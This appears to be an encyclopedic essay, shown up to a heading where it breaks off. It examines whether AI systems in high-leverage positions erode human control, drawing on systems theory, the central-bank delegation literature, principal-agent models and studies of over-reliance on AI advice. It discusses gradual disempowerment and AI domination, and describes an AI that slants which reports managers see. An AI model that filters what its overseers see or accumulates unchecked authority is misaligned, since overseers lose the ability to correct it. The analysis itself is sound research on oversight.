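# AI systems in high-leverage positions and the loss of human control

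## The argument and the terms it rests on

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly do work that people used to do, and researchers disagree about when this causes people to lose control of their organisations, economies and governments. One argument is that the amount of work AI does matters less than the positions it fills. Whoever holds certain positions steers everything below them by setting goals, changing the structure, writing rules or deciding who sees what. If AI systems come to fill those positions, people could lose control even if no AI system seizes power and people still do much of the work.

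Two imaginary offices illustrate the claim. In the first, AI does most of the routine work, such as answering customers, checking invoices and writing code, while people decide what the office is for, write its rules and choose which reports to read. In the second, people do most of the routine work, but AI drafts the rules and selects which reports and complaints reach the managers. According to the argument examined here, the second office has given up more control, even though AI does more hours of work in the first. That conclusion is open to dispute, since the second office's managers still sign the rules and could look for the complaints the AI left out if they thought to.

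### Leverage points and the people who hold them

The idea that some places in a system matter far more than others comes from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a company, a city or an ecosystem act on one another over time. Donella Meadows, who trained under the systems analyst Jay Forrester at MIT, used the term *leverage point* for a place in a system where a small change produces a large change in how the whole behaves. She wrote her first list of such places on a flip chart, in the middle of a meeting about the new global trade regime, because the control measures under discussion struck her as puny. That list had nine items and appeared in Whole Earth's *Places to Intervene in a System* (1997). Her 1999 essay *Leverage Points* has twelve. From weakest to strongest:

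"Leverage Points: Places to Intervene in a System" lists twelve places to intervene, from least to most effective: (12) numbers, such as taxes and standards; (11) the size of buffers, such as reserve stocks; (10) the physical layout of stocks and flows, such as a road network; (9) the length of delays; (8) the strength of error-correcting feedback loops; (7) the strength of self-reinforcing feedback loops; (6) who has access to what information; (5) the rules; (4) self-organisation, the system's power to add to or change its own structure; (3) the goals; (2) the mindset from which the goals and rules arise; and (1) the power to step outside any one mindset.

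The four leverage points that concern this argument are information flows, rules, self-organisation and goals, and Meadows gave examples of each. For information flows she cited a 1986 requirement that American factories publicly report their emissions of hazardous air pollutants. There were no fines or legal limits on those emissions, yet they had fallen 40 percent by 1990. For rules she pointed to Mikhail Gorbachev's changes to the Soviet economy, though he also opened up information at the same time, so the example does not involve rules alone. Her examples of self-organisation include the immune system, which can develop responses to new infections. For goals she chose Ronald Reagan, who announced the aim of getting government off people's backs and led a great many people in a new direction.

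Meadows wrote for people who want to change a system and need to find a leverage point and work out which way to push it. Writers on AI governance have mostly kept to that purpose. *Decoding the Black Box* (2025), for instance, treats transparent data practices, broad consultation and regular audits as leverage points that regulators and developers can use on AI. The argument here depends instead on who is already in a position to act on leverage points. A *leverage position* is a role whose holder can act on a high leverage point by setting goals, changing structure, writing rules or shaping information flows.

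Meadows thought it mattered who holds a leverage point. In her 1999 retelling of the flip-chart story, the third item is the distribution of power over the rules, where the 1997 text has self-organisation. But her ranking also creates a problem for the argument. In the Whole Earth version, she put firing people and hiring new ones at the very bottom, among the numbers, because different people working the same faucets with the same information, rules and goals will not change a system much. Bill Clinton, she remarked, was different from George Bush, "but not all that different". So it is not enough for an AI system to replace a person in a senior position. The replacement matters if whoever holds the position can really alter goals, rules, structure or information, as Reagan did, and if an AI system would alter them differently from the person it replaced.

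### What it means to be in control

Most definitions of "AI loss of control" concern control over the AI system itself: whether anyone can constrain it or oversee it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, begin from what people want to achieve. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise by wanting it, because it comes anyway, and nobody controls a fair lottery by winning it once. Whoever sets the goals is an "entity" in their vocabulary, and whatever the entity uses to reach them is its "system". A person, a company or a country can be an entity, and so can an AI system that behaves in a sufficiently goal-directed way. Control then has four requirements:

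- The entity can keep setting goals, and can drop or replace the ones that fail.
- Its system runs a working control loop, which senses the surroundings, decides what to do, acts, and senses again.
- The system has enough capacity to cope with whatever its surroundings throw at it (the technical term is *requisite variety*), as a heater must be strong enough for a blizzard.
- The goals of the system's parts, including any people or machines with goals of their own, agree well enough with the goals of the whole.

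Nothing in this list requires an entity to do the work itself. Chin and colleagues give the example of a delivery company that sets routes, schedules and bonuses but lets drivers decide how to handle the truck and unload the parcels. The parcels arrive on time, and the company is in control of what it cares about. This is *delegation*, handing a task or decision to another party, with or without the power to take it back. Delegation is sometimes necessary for control, because managers who dictate every step to skilled staff can get worse solutions and lose control of the larger goal.

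The people in the first office are in roughly the same position as the delivery company. In the second office, AI does the managers' sensing by selecting what they see, and it drafts the constraints they use to steer everyone else. If the selection is poor or slanted, the managers will base their decisions on a false picture and may have no way to notice.

Chin and colleagues write f(g, s) = yes when a goal g is plausible and a system s can reliably achieve it. An entity is in control *of a particular goal* g if it has some system s for which f(g, s) = yes. To be in control without qualification, it must also be free to set the goals and must choose ones it has the means to reach. Suppose an AI system picks a firm's quarterly targets and the firm hits every one. The firm is in control of each target, but its managers may not be in control at all, because they did not choose the targets and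 perhaps could not have chosen others. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* therefore insists that any claim about control should name who has it and at what level.

### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual disempowerment* means that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state because AI replaces them step by step, without a takeover. The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025). At the limit, people can no longer command resources or meaningfully affect outcomes.

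*Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, a later essay by one of the co-authors, places the idea on a spectrum from AI suddenly seizing power to people gradually handing it over, with many scenarios in between involving some recklessness or negligence. The essay also summarizes the main argument of the 2025 paper, which is that companies and governments pursue profit, growth or security, and have so far needed people to do it but may stop needing them. This argument competes with the argument from leverage positions and leads to the opposite conclusion about the two offices. If people have influence because their work is needed, then the first office, where AI does most of the work, is the one to worry about.

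In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three of the losses that "disempowerment" covers. *Domination* occurs when AI systems have illegitimate power over people, where power is roughly the ability to make people do what they otherwise would not. Legitimate power need not disempower anyone. For example, a basketball coach who decides on training and positions, with the team's consent and for its good, does not disempower the players. *Incapacitation* is the loss of people's capacity to build a good daily life, with food, shelter, friends and something meaningful to do. *Disenfranchisement* is the loss of humanity's influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

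Bales developed these categories for the case in which AI systems actively seize power, and he set aside the slower case in which widespread AI makes the world too complex for people to steer. Applying them here extends them beyond their original use, but they still fit the second office fairly well. Its staff need not be incapacitated, since they have jobs, salaries and free time. Whether anyone dominates them depends on what makes power illegitimate, which Bales mostly leaves open. The closest match is disenfranchisement, applied to a workplace instead of a civilisation. The match is imperfect because an AI system that selects what managers read may work by changing what they believe and want, and Bales treats the shaping of beliefs and preferences as a related but separate problem.

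Another of his distinctions is perhaps the best reason to look at positions at all. One party can become more able to get things done without making another less able. A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth, and the patients gain health. Domination is different, because one party can dominate only by dominating someone else. AI output is like the cure, since more AI-written code in the first office does not by itself take anything from the people who decide what the code is for. Positions from which someone sets goals or filters information are scarcer. People and AI can share such a position, but the more the AI system's choice settles a matter, the less the manager's choice does.

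### The argument, step by step

With these terms in place the argument runs as follows.

1. Positions differ in leverage. Roles whose holders set goals, change structure, write rules or shape information flows do more to determine how the whole behaves than other roles do.
2. AI systems are moving into the high-leverage positions.
3. Whoever fills a high-leverage position steers the work below it, no matter who does that work.
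4. Once AI fills such a position, people cannot easily take it back.
5. So people lose control, even where they still do much of the work.

The argument has no known founding text. It combines Meadows's systems theory with the literature on disempowerment, and the combination is new enough to deserve suspicion. None of the framings in *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment* ranks positions by leverage, although one concerns the outsourcing of decisions to AI. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) comes close. It sorts power into economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical kinds, and finds AI's power most obvious in the epistemic (control over information) and the narrative (control over the stories people share). This agrees with the claim that AI is entering positions that shape information flows, but the paper does not rank the kinds of power by effect, as Meadows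 ranked leverage points.

The premises need different kinds of support. One is the factual claim that AI is moving into high-leverage positions, which could be true of information flows but false of goals. Another is that whoever holds a position steers the work below it. This seems a safe assumption for the delivery company, with its routes and bonuses, but much less safe for an AI system whose drafts a committee rewrites every week.

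The argument depends mostly on the claim that people cannot easily take a position back. If the managers of the second office can resume writing the rules next Monday, they have delegated but kept control, because control includes the ability to re-set goals. The reasons to doubt that they could are mainly about competition. The essay on the ten framings compares AI to an underling so skilled that an employer with rivals has to rely on him even though nobody trusts him. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, since countries that forgo the economic benefits may fall behind countries that do not. Both are predictions from incentives rather than observations of an organisation that tried to take a position back and failed.

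The conclusion is also a matter of degree. Chin and colleagues stress that losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. A company that lets AI write its travel-expense rules and then cannot undo them has lost control of travel expenses, but we would need much more evidence to show that it has lost control of its purpose.

### A separate claim about measurement

People who accept the argument often make a further, practical claim, that a *delegation record* would measure lost control better than counts of AI use or output do. A delegation record lists the leverage positions in an organisation or society and states how far AI holds each one and whether people can take it back. It would show more lost control in the second office than in the first, whereas a count would show the reverse. Kulveit and colleagues list among their open questions how to tell AI that usefully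 extends human abilities from AI that displaces human influence. A count of use cannot answer that question, because both kinds of AI add to it.

Even if the argument is sound, the record could be useless if outsiders cannot observe who really holds a position or if insiders disagree about it. The record could also be worth keeping even if people turn out to be good at taking positions back, since it would show them doing so. It would miss at least one kind of loss of control. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control without AI gaining any, and one of their examples is a court system swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. Judges could hold every leverage position in such a court, and a delegation record would show nothing wrong.

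## Why some positions steer a system more than others

The argument's first premise is that some roles do more than others to determine how the whole system behaves. This premise rests on Meadows's ranking, which puts goals near the top and numbers, such as tax rates, at the bottom. A model with a single variable shows why that order is plausible and where it fails.

### One goal and one speed of correction

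Let x be a quantity that someone tries to hold at a goal g, such as the number of staff in a department. At each step, x moves part of the way towards the goal:

next x = x + k(g − x)

The number k is the speed of correction. With k = 0.1 the department closes a tenth of the gap at each step, and with k = 0.5 it closes half. Suppose it has 10 staff and a goal of 20. At the slower speed x goes to 11, then 11.9, then 12.71, and takes 44 steps to come within 0.1 of the goal. At the faster speed it goes to 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and gets equally close in seven steps. At either speed x ends at 20, or at 30 if the goal changes to 30.

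Each step multiplies the gap, g − x, by 1 − k, so after t steps the gap is (1 − k)^t times its original size. As long as 1 − k lies between −1 and 1, the gap shrinks towards zero and x settles at g. The speed k affects how x gets there but not where it ends up.

| Speed k | Goal g | x after 1 step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | Where x ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 11 | 14.1 | 16.5 | 20 |
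| 0.5 | 20 | 15 | 19.7 | 19.99 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 12 | 18.2 | 23.0 | 30 |
| 2.5 | 20 | 35 | 95.9 | −556.7 | never settles |

Even here, the goal matters more only after enough steps. After one step, raising the speed to 0.5 brings x to 15, while raising the goal to 30 brings it only to 12. Raising the goal does not produce the higher x until the seventh step. In her 1997 article, which Nonprofit Quarterly later reprinted, Meadows granted that numbers can be important in the short term and to anyone standing directly in the flow, but she thought they rarely change how a system behaves.

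The model also makes goals look stronger than they often are, because it has only one feedback loop. Meadows considered the goal of a single loop, such as a thermostat setting, a small leverage point, and reserved the high rank for the goals of entire systems. Suppose we add a second loop, in which a board wants 20 staff and at each step closes a fifth of the gap between the department's goal and its own. If the department head raises g to 30, it falls back to 21.1 after ten steps, and x eventually settles at 20. The head has little leverage, even though the job includes setting goals. The same would be true of an AI system in that job, so its leverage depends partly on whether anyone above it resets the goals it chooses.

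### When a number matters more than a goal

The last row of the table has the same goal as the first but a much higher speed, k = 2.5, so each step multiplies the gap by −1.5. The department overshoots to 35, overcorrects to −2.5, rises to 53.75, and keeps swinging more widely. A real department cannot have a negative number of staff, so the process would break down before reaching that point. Changing the goal to 30 would not help, because x would swing around 30 in the same way.

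The threshold is at k = 2. The swings die out at k = 1.9 and grow at k = 2.1, so near the threshold a small change in a mere parameter determines whether the goal has any effect. The goal also has no effect at the other extreme, k = 0, where x stays at 10 whatever goal anyone announces, as it would in an organisation whose staff ignore the board.

Meadows thought the most common critical number was the length of a delay. She had once used a shower in an old London hotel where the water took at least a minute to respond to the tap, and she alternately froze and scalded. The model behaves similarly if the department corrects itself using the previous step's staff count instead of the current one. At k = 1.2 with up-to-date figures, each step multiplies the gap by −0.2, so the gap soon becomes negligible. With figures one step old, x climbs to 34, drops to 0.88, then climbs past 45. The goal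 and the speed of correction are the same in both cases, but the delay has lowered the threshold from k = 2 to k = 1.

Meadows called her list "tentative" and its order "slithery", and said that every item on it has exceptions. For example, a number becomes a leverage point when it moves into a range that sets off something higher on the list. She thought this was uncommon because most systems have evolved or been designed to stay out of sensitive ranges. That is less reassuring for an organisation that has just handed part of its work to much faster machines, because its delays and correction speeds have changed and it may have no experience of where the new thresholds lie.

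Donella Meadows repeated a favourite story of her teacher Jay Forrester, who would find a company's leverage point and then discover that everyone there was already pushing it in the wrong direction. So a person can have leverage without control, if they hold a leverage position but don't get what they want from it.

### Rules about who makes the rules

Meadows drew on her experience as an analyst to rank goals and rules above day-to-day decisions. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom reached a comparable ordering through field studies of communities that share fisheries, forests and irrigation water. *Governing the Commons* (1990) separates three levels of rules. *Operational rules* govern everyday choices, such as who may fish where. *Collective-choice rules* govern how people make and change the operational rules. *Constitutional rules* determine who may take part in this rule-making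 and by what procedure.

One of Elinor Ostrom's cases is the fishery at Alanya, in Turkey. The fishers there drew lots for fishing spots and then moved along one spot each day, so that everyone had a turn at the good ones. These were operational rules. Members of the local cooperative worked them out over years of trial and error, which was collective choice. They could do so partly because of a rule at the constitutional level, a national law that gave cooperatives authority over local arrangements.

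Ostrom observed that people change the rules at one level within a deeper set of rules that stays fixed for the time being, and that deeper rules are usually harder to change and take more resources to change. Meadows similarly said that the higher the leverage point, the more the system resists changing it. She also considered the American Supreme Court more powerful than Congress, because the Court interprets the Constitution, which contains the rules for writing the rules.

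But the two orderings measure different things. Ostrom's ranks rules by which ones set the terms for changing others, which indicates little about how large an effect each rule has. A constitutional rule can go unused for decades while an operational rule determines who eats. Her levels also don't have to be separate jobs. The Alanya fishers who followed the rotation in the morning could argue about it at the cooperative in the evening. An AI system that took over assigning fishing spots would hold an operational position, and the fishers could still change its instructions as long as they kept meeting.

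### The central bank as a model of delegation

Economists have drawn a similar distinction for one very powerful institution, the central bank. *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (Debelle and Fischer, 1994) distinguishes two kinds of independence. A central bank has *goal independence* if it is free to set the final goals of monetary policy, for instance by deciding that stable output matters more than stable prices. It has *instrument independence* if it is free to choose the means of pursuing its goals. The paper's example of a bank with only instrument independence is the Reserve Bank of New Zealand, whose contract with the government spelled out its goals but left the method to the bank. A bank ordered to make the money supply grow at a given rate would have neither kind, apart from some technical decisions about how to reach that rate.

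In the model, New Zealand's government chose g and the bank chose how to get there. This gave the bank a lot of power, because interest rates affect mortgages, jobs and prices across the whole country. That power is hard to place on Meadows's list. She cited the Federal Reserve's changes to interest rates as an example of adjusting a number without ending business cycles. But in the next paragraph she called interest rates an exception, because they control how strongly self-reinforcing loops run. An institution whose position is near the bottom of the list can apparently still be among the most powerful in the country.

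Goals and means are also hard to separate. In 1991 Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, faced rising inflation. Debelle and Fischer point out that it could have raised short-term interest rates to about 15 percent, which would have prevented some of that inflation but deepened the slump. It chose to move more gradually. In the autumn of 1993 it decided against cutting rates quickly, which slowed the recovery. Both were choices about the speed of correction, which has no effect on where x ends in the model but did affect how many people in Germany lost work during the correction.

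The output lost in reducing inflation can vary widely. Debelle and Fischer estimated that for each percentage point of inflation removed in the early 1980s, the United States lost output worth 1.83 percent of a year's GDP. In Germany, where the process ran from 1981 to 1986, the loss was 3.56 percent. Speed is only one possible reason for the difference. But if a mandate requires low inflation without specifying how much unemployment is acceptable along the way, the central bank controls part of the goal as well as the policy instrument. Debelle and Fischer concluded that a bank isolated from political pressure should not make that trade-off by itself. They also observed that the Bundesbank had defined a clear mandate for itself, which comes close to choosing its own goal.

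Three devices can help make such a delegation revocable. In New Zealand, the contract stated the goal precisely enough for the government to see whether the bank had met it. Appointments can serve some of the same purpose. In a model by the economist Kenneth Rogoff, society chooses a central banker who dislikes inflation more than most people do, and the banker's preferences then serve as the bank's goals. Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model, which Debelle and Fischer describe in a footnote, lets the government overrule the banker at some loss to itself. The banker responds proportionately more strongly to large shocks than to small ones, because the government would accept that loss when a shock is large. The power to overrule therefore affects the bank's behaviour even if nobody uses it.

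Lohmann's model suggests treating revocability as a matter of degree, set by how much a government would lose by overruling its central bank. The bank has no independence if the government would lose nothing, and the power to overrule exists only on paper if the loss would be more than any government could bear. Ostrom's levels help explain why the loss varies. A government can renegotiate a contract with its own central bank fairly directly, but it has a harder time changing a treaty such as Maastricht, which set the terms for European monetary union and required national central banks to meet a standard of independence.

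Governments do change these arrangements. In 1994 Debelle and Fischer described the Bank of England as explicitly subservient to the Treasury. In 2017 Debelle presented *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect* at a conference on the Bank's twenty years of independence. But in that case a government gave power away, as governments also did in the changes the 1994 paper lists in Chile, France, Mexico, New Zealand and Venezuela. These changes show that the decision lay outside the banks, but they are much weaker evidence that a government could easily take the power back.

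An AI system that sets a retailer's prices under a profit target written by the managers is in a position much like that of New Zealand's central bank. Democracies have lived with powerful delegates of this kind for decades, which makes the delegation look less alarming. But a government that loses confidence in a central bank governor can appoint another economist, while the retailer might have no person or system able to set thousands of prices the morning after it switches the AI off. In that case, the managers' right to switch it off gives them little control.

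### Has anyone tested the ranking?

Meadows supported her ranking with cases, but most of them show only that one kind of intervention worked once. She described a subdivision of identical houses where households with the electricity meter in the front hall used 30 percent less electricity than those with it in the basement. She introduced this case with the words "the story goes", so it is hard to know how reliable it is. Even if it is accurate, it shows only that moving information can change behaviour. Supporting the ranking would require comparing the effect of moving the meter with that of another intervention, such as raising the price of electricity on the same street.

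Studies that use Meadows's list have mostly taken its order for granted. In *Leverage points for sustainability transformation* (2020), Dorninger, Abson and colleagues reviewed 301 empirical studies of interventions in food and energy systems and grouped her twelve points into four levels, from shallow to deep. Of the studies, 41 percent dealt with parameters, 17 percent with feedback loops, 37 percent with design (information flows, rules and the power to change structure), and 5 percent with the system's intent (its goals and the mindset behind them). They recommend addressing the deep points more directly, but they sorted interventions by presumed depth and did not measure whether the deeper ones achieved more. There may be little to measure yet, because so few studies deal with goals and mindsets.

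The Systems Thinking Alliance's *Transforming Systems with Leverage Points* reports criticism that the framework lacks empirical evidence and pays too little attention to context, institutions and power. Product on Purpose's *Leverage points*, a practitioners' page and not a strong source, found no controlled comparison showing that people who use the list choose better interventions. The only direct attempt at validation it identified was a 2014 study by Vodonick, which followed three cohousing communities for two years. That study is too small to establish a ranking of twelve items.

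Formal analysis looks more promising, because a modeller can change one thing at a time. Nathan Forrester's *Eigenvalue Analysis of Dominant Feedback Loops* (1983) proposed a way to calculate how much each feedback loop contributes to a model's behaviour. An *eigenvalue* is a number that describes how fast one pattern of behaviour grows, fades or oscillates. The staffing model has only one, 1 − k. Its *elasticity* is the percentage by which it changes when the strength of a loop changes by one percent. If k rises by one percent, from 0.5 to 0.505, the eigenvalue falls by one percent, from 0.5 to 0.495. A modeller can calculate this for every loop and rank the loops by the size of the effect.

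*Understanding model behavior using loops that matter* (2019) notes that this method can locate leverage points for controlling a system, provided the model represents the system accurately, which is hard to achieve for a company or a government. The method also needs models without sudden jumps or corners. This excludes many models in use, since even a rule such as "reorder when stock falls below fifty" is a problem. Forrester's method ranks loops separately for each pattern of behaviour and gives no overall ranking, so a loop that dominates a company's long-term growth may have little to do with its yearly ups and downs. When *Generalized modeling of empirical social-ecological systems* (2015) applied a later version of the method, individual links gave better insight into the social system than whole feedback loops did.

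A more basic difficulty is that raising the goal in the staffing model from 20 to 30 does not change the eigenvalue, because g does not appear in it. By this measure the goal has no leverage, although it alone determines where x ends up. In more complicated models, a new goal can change the eigenvalues by moving the system into a different range, but the method still measures how a system moves and not where it settles, so it cannot confirm or refute the claim that goals have more leverage than parameters.

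Li (2020), in *Structural Control Analysis of System Dynamics Models*, examines which parts of a model someone can steer from a given input. A system is *controllable* if its inputs can drive it from any state to any other in finite time. The structural version of the test needs only a diagram of what affects what, without exact numbers. Control can fail because some variable can't be reached from any input by following the arrows, or because too few separate influences feed a group of variables. For example, if one budget figure drives both the speed and the quality of a department's work, nobody can use that figure alone to set the two independently.

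Li finds that a single input can occasionally control a whole model but usually controls only part of it. The inputs must be ranked separately for each model. He adds that a believable model of a social system should not be fully controllable, since real societies cannot follow just any path. A system may also reach a state without being able to stay there. These points count against a universal scale for ranking positions, and somewhat against the idea that one position steers everything below it.

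Neither method handles the upper part of Meadows's list very well, because both start from a fixed diagram, and a new rule or a new flow of information changes the diagram itself. A modeller could build two versions and compare them, but leverage is about what a *small* change can do, so the modeller would need to decide what counts as an equally small change in each. A one percent change is a fair unit for comparing two numbers, but it can't be applied to a new voting rule. Until someone proposes a common unit, the claim that rules outrank numbers is not quite testable. Modellers do not seem to have tried very hard, either. *Places to intervene in a model*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes Meadows's leverage points as largely absent from the system modelling literature, and itself uses them to classify revisions to models.

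### What the first premise can support

There is still reason to look at certain positions first. If an organisation does correct itself towards a goal, and nothing at a higher level resets that goal, then whoever sets it determines what a great deal of other people's work leads to. Rules about who makes the rules also deserve early attention, because they determine how easily people can undo everything else. Meadows, Ostrom and the central-bank economists agree on roughly this much, although they started from quite different material.

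None of them supplies a fixed scale of power or numerical weights for an index. A manufacturer might have one AI system that writes its mission statement and another that decides how sharply to adjust orders when stock runs low. The first system ranks higher on Meadows's list. But if the staff never read the mission statement, and the ordering system reacts almost fast enough to make stock levels swing out of control, the managers should worry about the ordering system. To know which case they are in, they have to trace what each system's decisions change, who can reverse them, and how long that would take.

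## How authority passes to AI while people keep the title

An AI system can gain a leverage position without anyone appointing it. Suppose a manufacturer's head of purchasing decides which suppliers the company may use. Everyone who buys for the company must follow her list of approved suppliers, so her job is a modest leverage position.

At first, an AI system writes an assessment of each supplier that applies, and the person who approves the company's suppliers reads it alongside the accounts and inspection reports. This saves the company money because the system does in a minute what took an analyst a day. Some months later, the approval form starts arriving with the system's recommendation already ticked. She can accept it with one click, but must write an explanation to reject it. This saves time, but it also changes what she has to answer for. If she accepts the recommendation and the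 supplier goes bankrupt, she followed the company's process, but if she rejects it and the supplier she chose instead goes bankrupt, there is a written record that the decision was hers.

Then competitors begin approving suppliers within a day. Her company wants to match them, applications pile up, and she opens the inspection reports only when something looks odd. Two years later, the analysts have left, nobody in her office remembers how to assess a supplier from scratch, and she signs whatever reaches her desk.

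Nobody in this story decided that AI should choose the suppliers. The company brought the system in to cut costs, then began following its advice by default because of speed and liability. Competition led the company to check the advice less, and the arrangement became hard to leave because staff had lost skills. Real organisations may take these steps in another order or stop partway. Liability also helps explain why she keeps her title, because the company still needs a person who is responsible for the list.

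### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models this gap between title and influence for human subordinates. *Formal authority* is the recognised right to decide, and *real authority* is effective control over the decision. For example, shareholders have limited control over their board, which top executives may dominate, and those executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' proposals.

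In the model, a principal holds formal authority and an agent advises her. They face three or more possible projects that look identical until somebody investigates. The best project for her would bring her a profit of B. The agent's favourite may or may not be the same project. At least one project is bad enough that neither of them would choose blindly. The principal has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the agent has probability e.

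If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite, whatever the agent recommends. If only the agent is informed, he recommends his favourite and she approves it, because picking a different project at random could be a disaster. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The agent's real authority is therefore the chance that he is informed and she is not, which is (1 − E)e. With made-up numbers for the head of purchasing:

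| | E | e | She decides: E | The AI system decides: (1 − E)e | Nothing happens: (1 − E)(1 − e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI system arrives | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Two years later | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.855 | 0.045 |

The AI system's share of the decisions rises from 20 percent to 85.5 percent, though no one's title changes. Better AI explains only part of the rise. If e had risen to 0.95 and she had kept checking as before, the system would have decided 38 percent of cases. If she had stopped checking and the system had not changed, it would have decided 45 percent.

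Whether this is bad for her depends on how closely the agent's interests match hers, which Aghion and Tirole measure with a congruence parameter, α, between 0 and 1. The agent's favourite project brings the principal αB on average, so her expected profit, before the cost of her own investigating, is EB + (1 − E)eαB. At α = 0.9 she gets 0.78B in the first row of the table and 0.87B in the second, so she gains by giving up most of her real authority. At α = 0.3 her profit drops from 0.66B to 0.36B. The two rows give her the same expected profit at an α of about 0.76, or somewhat lower if we count the effort she saves.

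In the same model, even a conscientious principal checks less as the AI system improves, because the value to her of a little more investigation is proportional to (1 − αe)B. At α = 0.9, this falls from 0.55B to 0.145B, so continuing to read every inspection report would waste her time. Urgency also reduces checking. In a version of the model where waiting costs money, Aghion and Tirole find that the principal is more likely to approve without looking properly when the decision is more urgent.

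### Where an AI adviser departs from the model

Aghion and Tirole treat α as fixed and known, but the head of purchasing has to estimate it, partly by checking. If a software update made the system favour cheap suppliers over reliable ones, she would probably notice much sooner at E = 0.6 than at E = 0.1.

They also assume that an agent who has learned nothing admits it and recommends doing nothing. But a language model can give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so she could approve a mistake in the 4.5 percent of cases in the second row where nothing now happens.

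In Aghion and Tirole's model, bosses have a reason to step back that hardly applies to AI. A human subordinate investigates harder when he expects his boss to overrule him less often. Aghion and Tirole even conclude that a well-run firm always keeps its managers overloaded, because subordinates can trust a busy boss not to interfere. An AI system doesn't assess a supplier any better when a manager is too busy to read its assessment, so she gains only time by stepping back.

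A principal who knows very little still benefits from formal authority because she can refuse to sign until the agent supplies evidence that she can verify and that rules out the worst options. An approval form that required a dated inspection certificate would preserve more of her authority than one that required a confident summary. Refusing to sign works less well if the AI system also has *agenda control*, power over which options reach her.

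### How well people check AI advice

In the model, an informed principal always knows when to overrule, and experiments test whether people do in practice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines *over-reliance* as accepting incorrect AI advice and *under-reliance* as rejecting correct advice. Reliance is appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

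In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report three preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. The questions came from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people stop to question a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly, and they consulted it on more than half the trials. In the first experiment, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people without a chatbot when the AI was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after errors. Time pressure, payment for correct answers and feedback all changed overall performance, but accuracy still depended on whether the AI was right.

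According to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, people who received AI help accepted correct answers 93 percent of the time and wrong ones 80 percent. Kyle Orland's Ars Technica article *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* gives a lower figure across all three experiments, with participants accepting faulty reasoning 73.2 percent of the time and overruling it 19.7 percent.

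The gap between those acceptance rates matters more than either rate alone. It is zero for someone who can't tell good advice from bad and 100 points for someone who always can. The Next Web's figures imply a gap of 13 points. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested four versions of an advice interface. In one version, participants accepted 67.8 percent of the correct advice and 56.2 percent of the incorrect advice, a gap of 11.6 points. In another, they accepted 77.4 percent and 64.6 percent, a gap of 12.8. Changing the interface made people more willing to follow the AI without making them much better at judging its advice. The tasks were different, so the similarity to Shaw and Nave's result may be a coincidence.

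Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* overrode the AI in 30.5 percent of trials, but about two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. An organisation therefore can't treat the number of overrides as proof of human control, since most of them may be mistakes.

Other settings produce much less over-reliance. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with AI help. The AI misled people in only 1.7 percent of the cases where they had started with the right answer, and people missed 3.9 percent of their opportunities to benefit from its help. But when AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, over-reliance rose above 10 percent. This is a problem for an organisation that uses one AI system to check another and shows a manager that both agree.

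People seem to do worst on the cases where they are most needed. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a common safeguard, in which the AI handles the items it is confident about and passes the rest to people. The AI was wrong on 76 of the 122 items it passed on. Showing people the AI's outputs raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on the items it got right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on the items it got wrong. On the items it got wrong, people adopted its answer more often than not.

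### Checking at work

Participants in laboratory studies have no backlog or boss. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. The officer measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company has accepted. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored.

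The company reached its target in the tenth month, by which time each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests. Within months of the announcement, automated review was covering more than human review, and the remaining human reviews were increasingly approvals without comment. The company's chosen measure of success did not capture this change, which looks a lot like what happened to the head of purchasing.

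Yet the rates at which developers reversed changes or fixed them after merging stayed flat. If the AI's code was good, reviewers were right to look less closely, as the model predicts for a high α. But developers can reverse only the faults that somebody notices, and nobody can tell whether a reviewer who approves without comment has read the code, except by planting errors to see who catches them. Aghion and Tirole also caution that a boss who rarely overrules subordinates may still be firmly in charge, because subordinates don't propose projects they know the boss will reject.

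Evidence from public code is also mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related code projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without signs of AI, and the rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. Among heavily automated contributors, which the paper calls fleet operators, the rate was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, and it later fell below 30 percent. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that across 278,790 review conversations, people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. It also reports that many AI-generated pull requests get no review. Both findings can be true if reviewers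 spend their limited time on a few changes and approve the rest with little scrutiny or ignore them.

Code review is at most a minor leverage position. These studies show that reviewers can check less when their workload is heavy, but they don't show that executives or lawmakers check AI advice just as little.

### Handing over personal decisions

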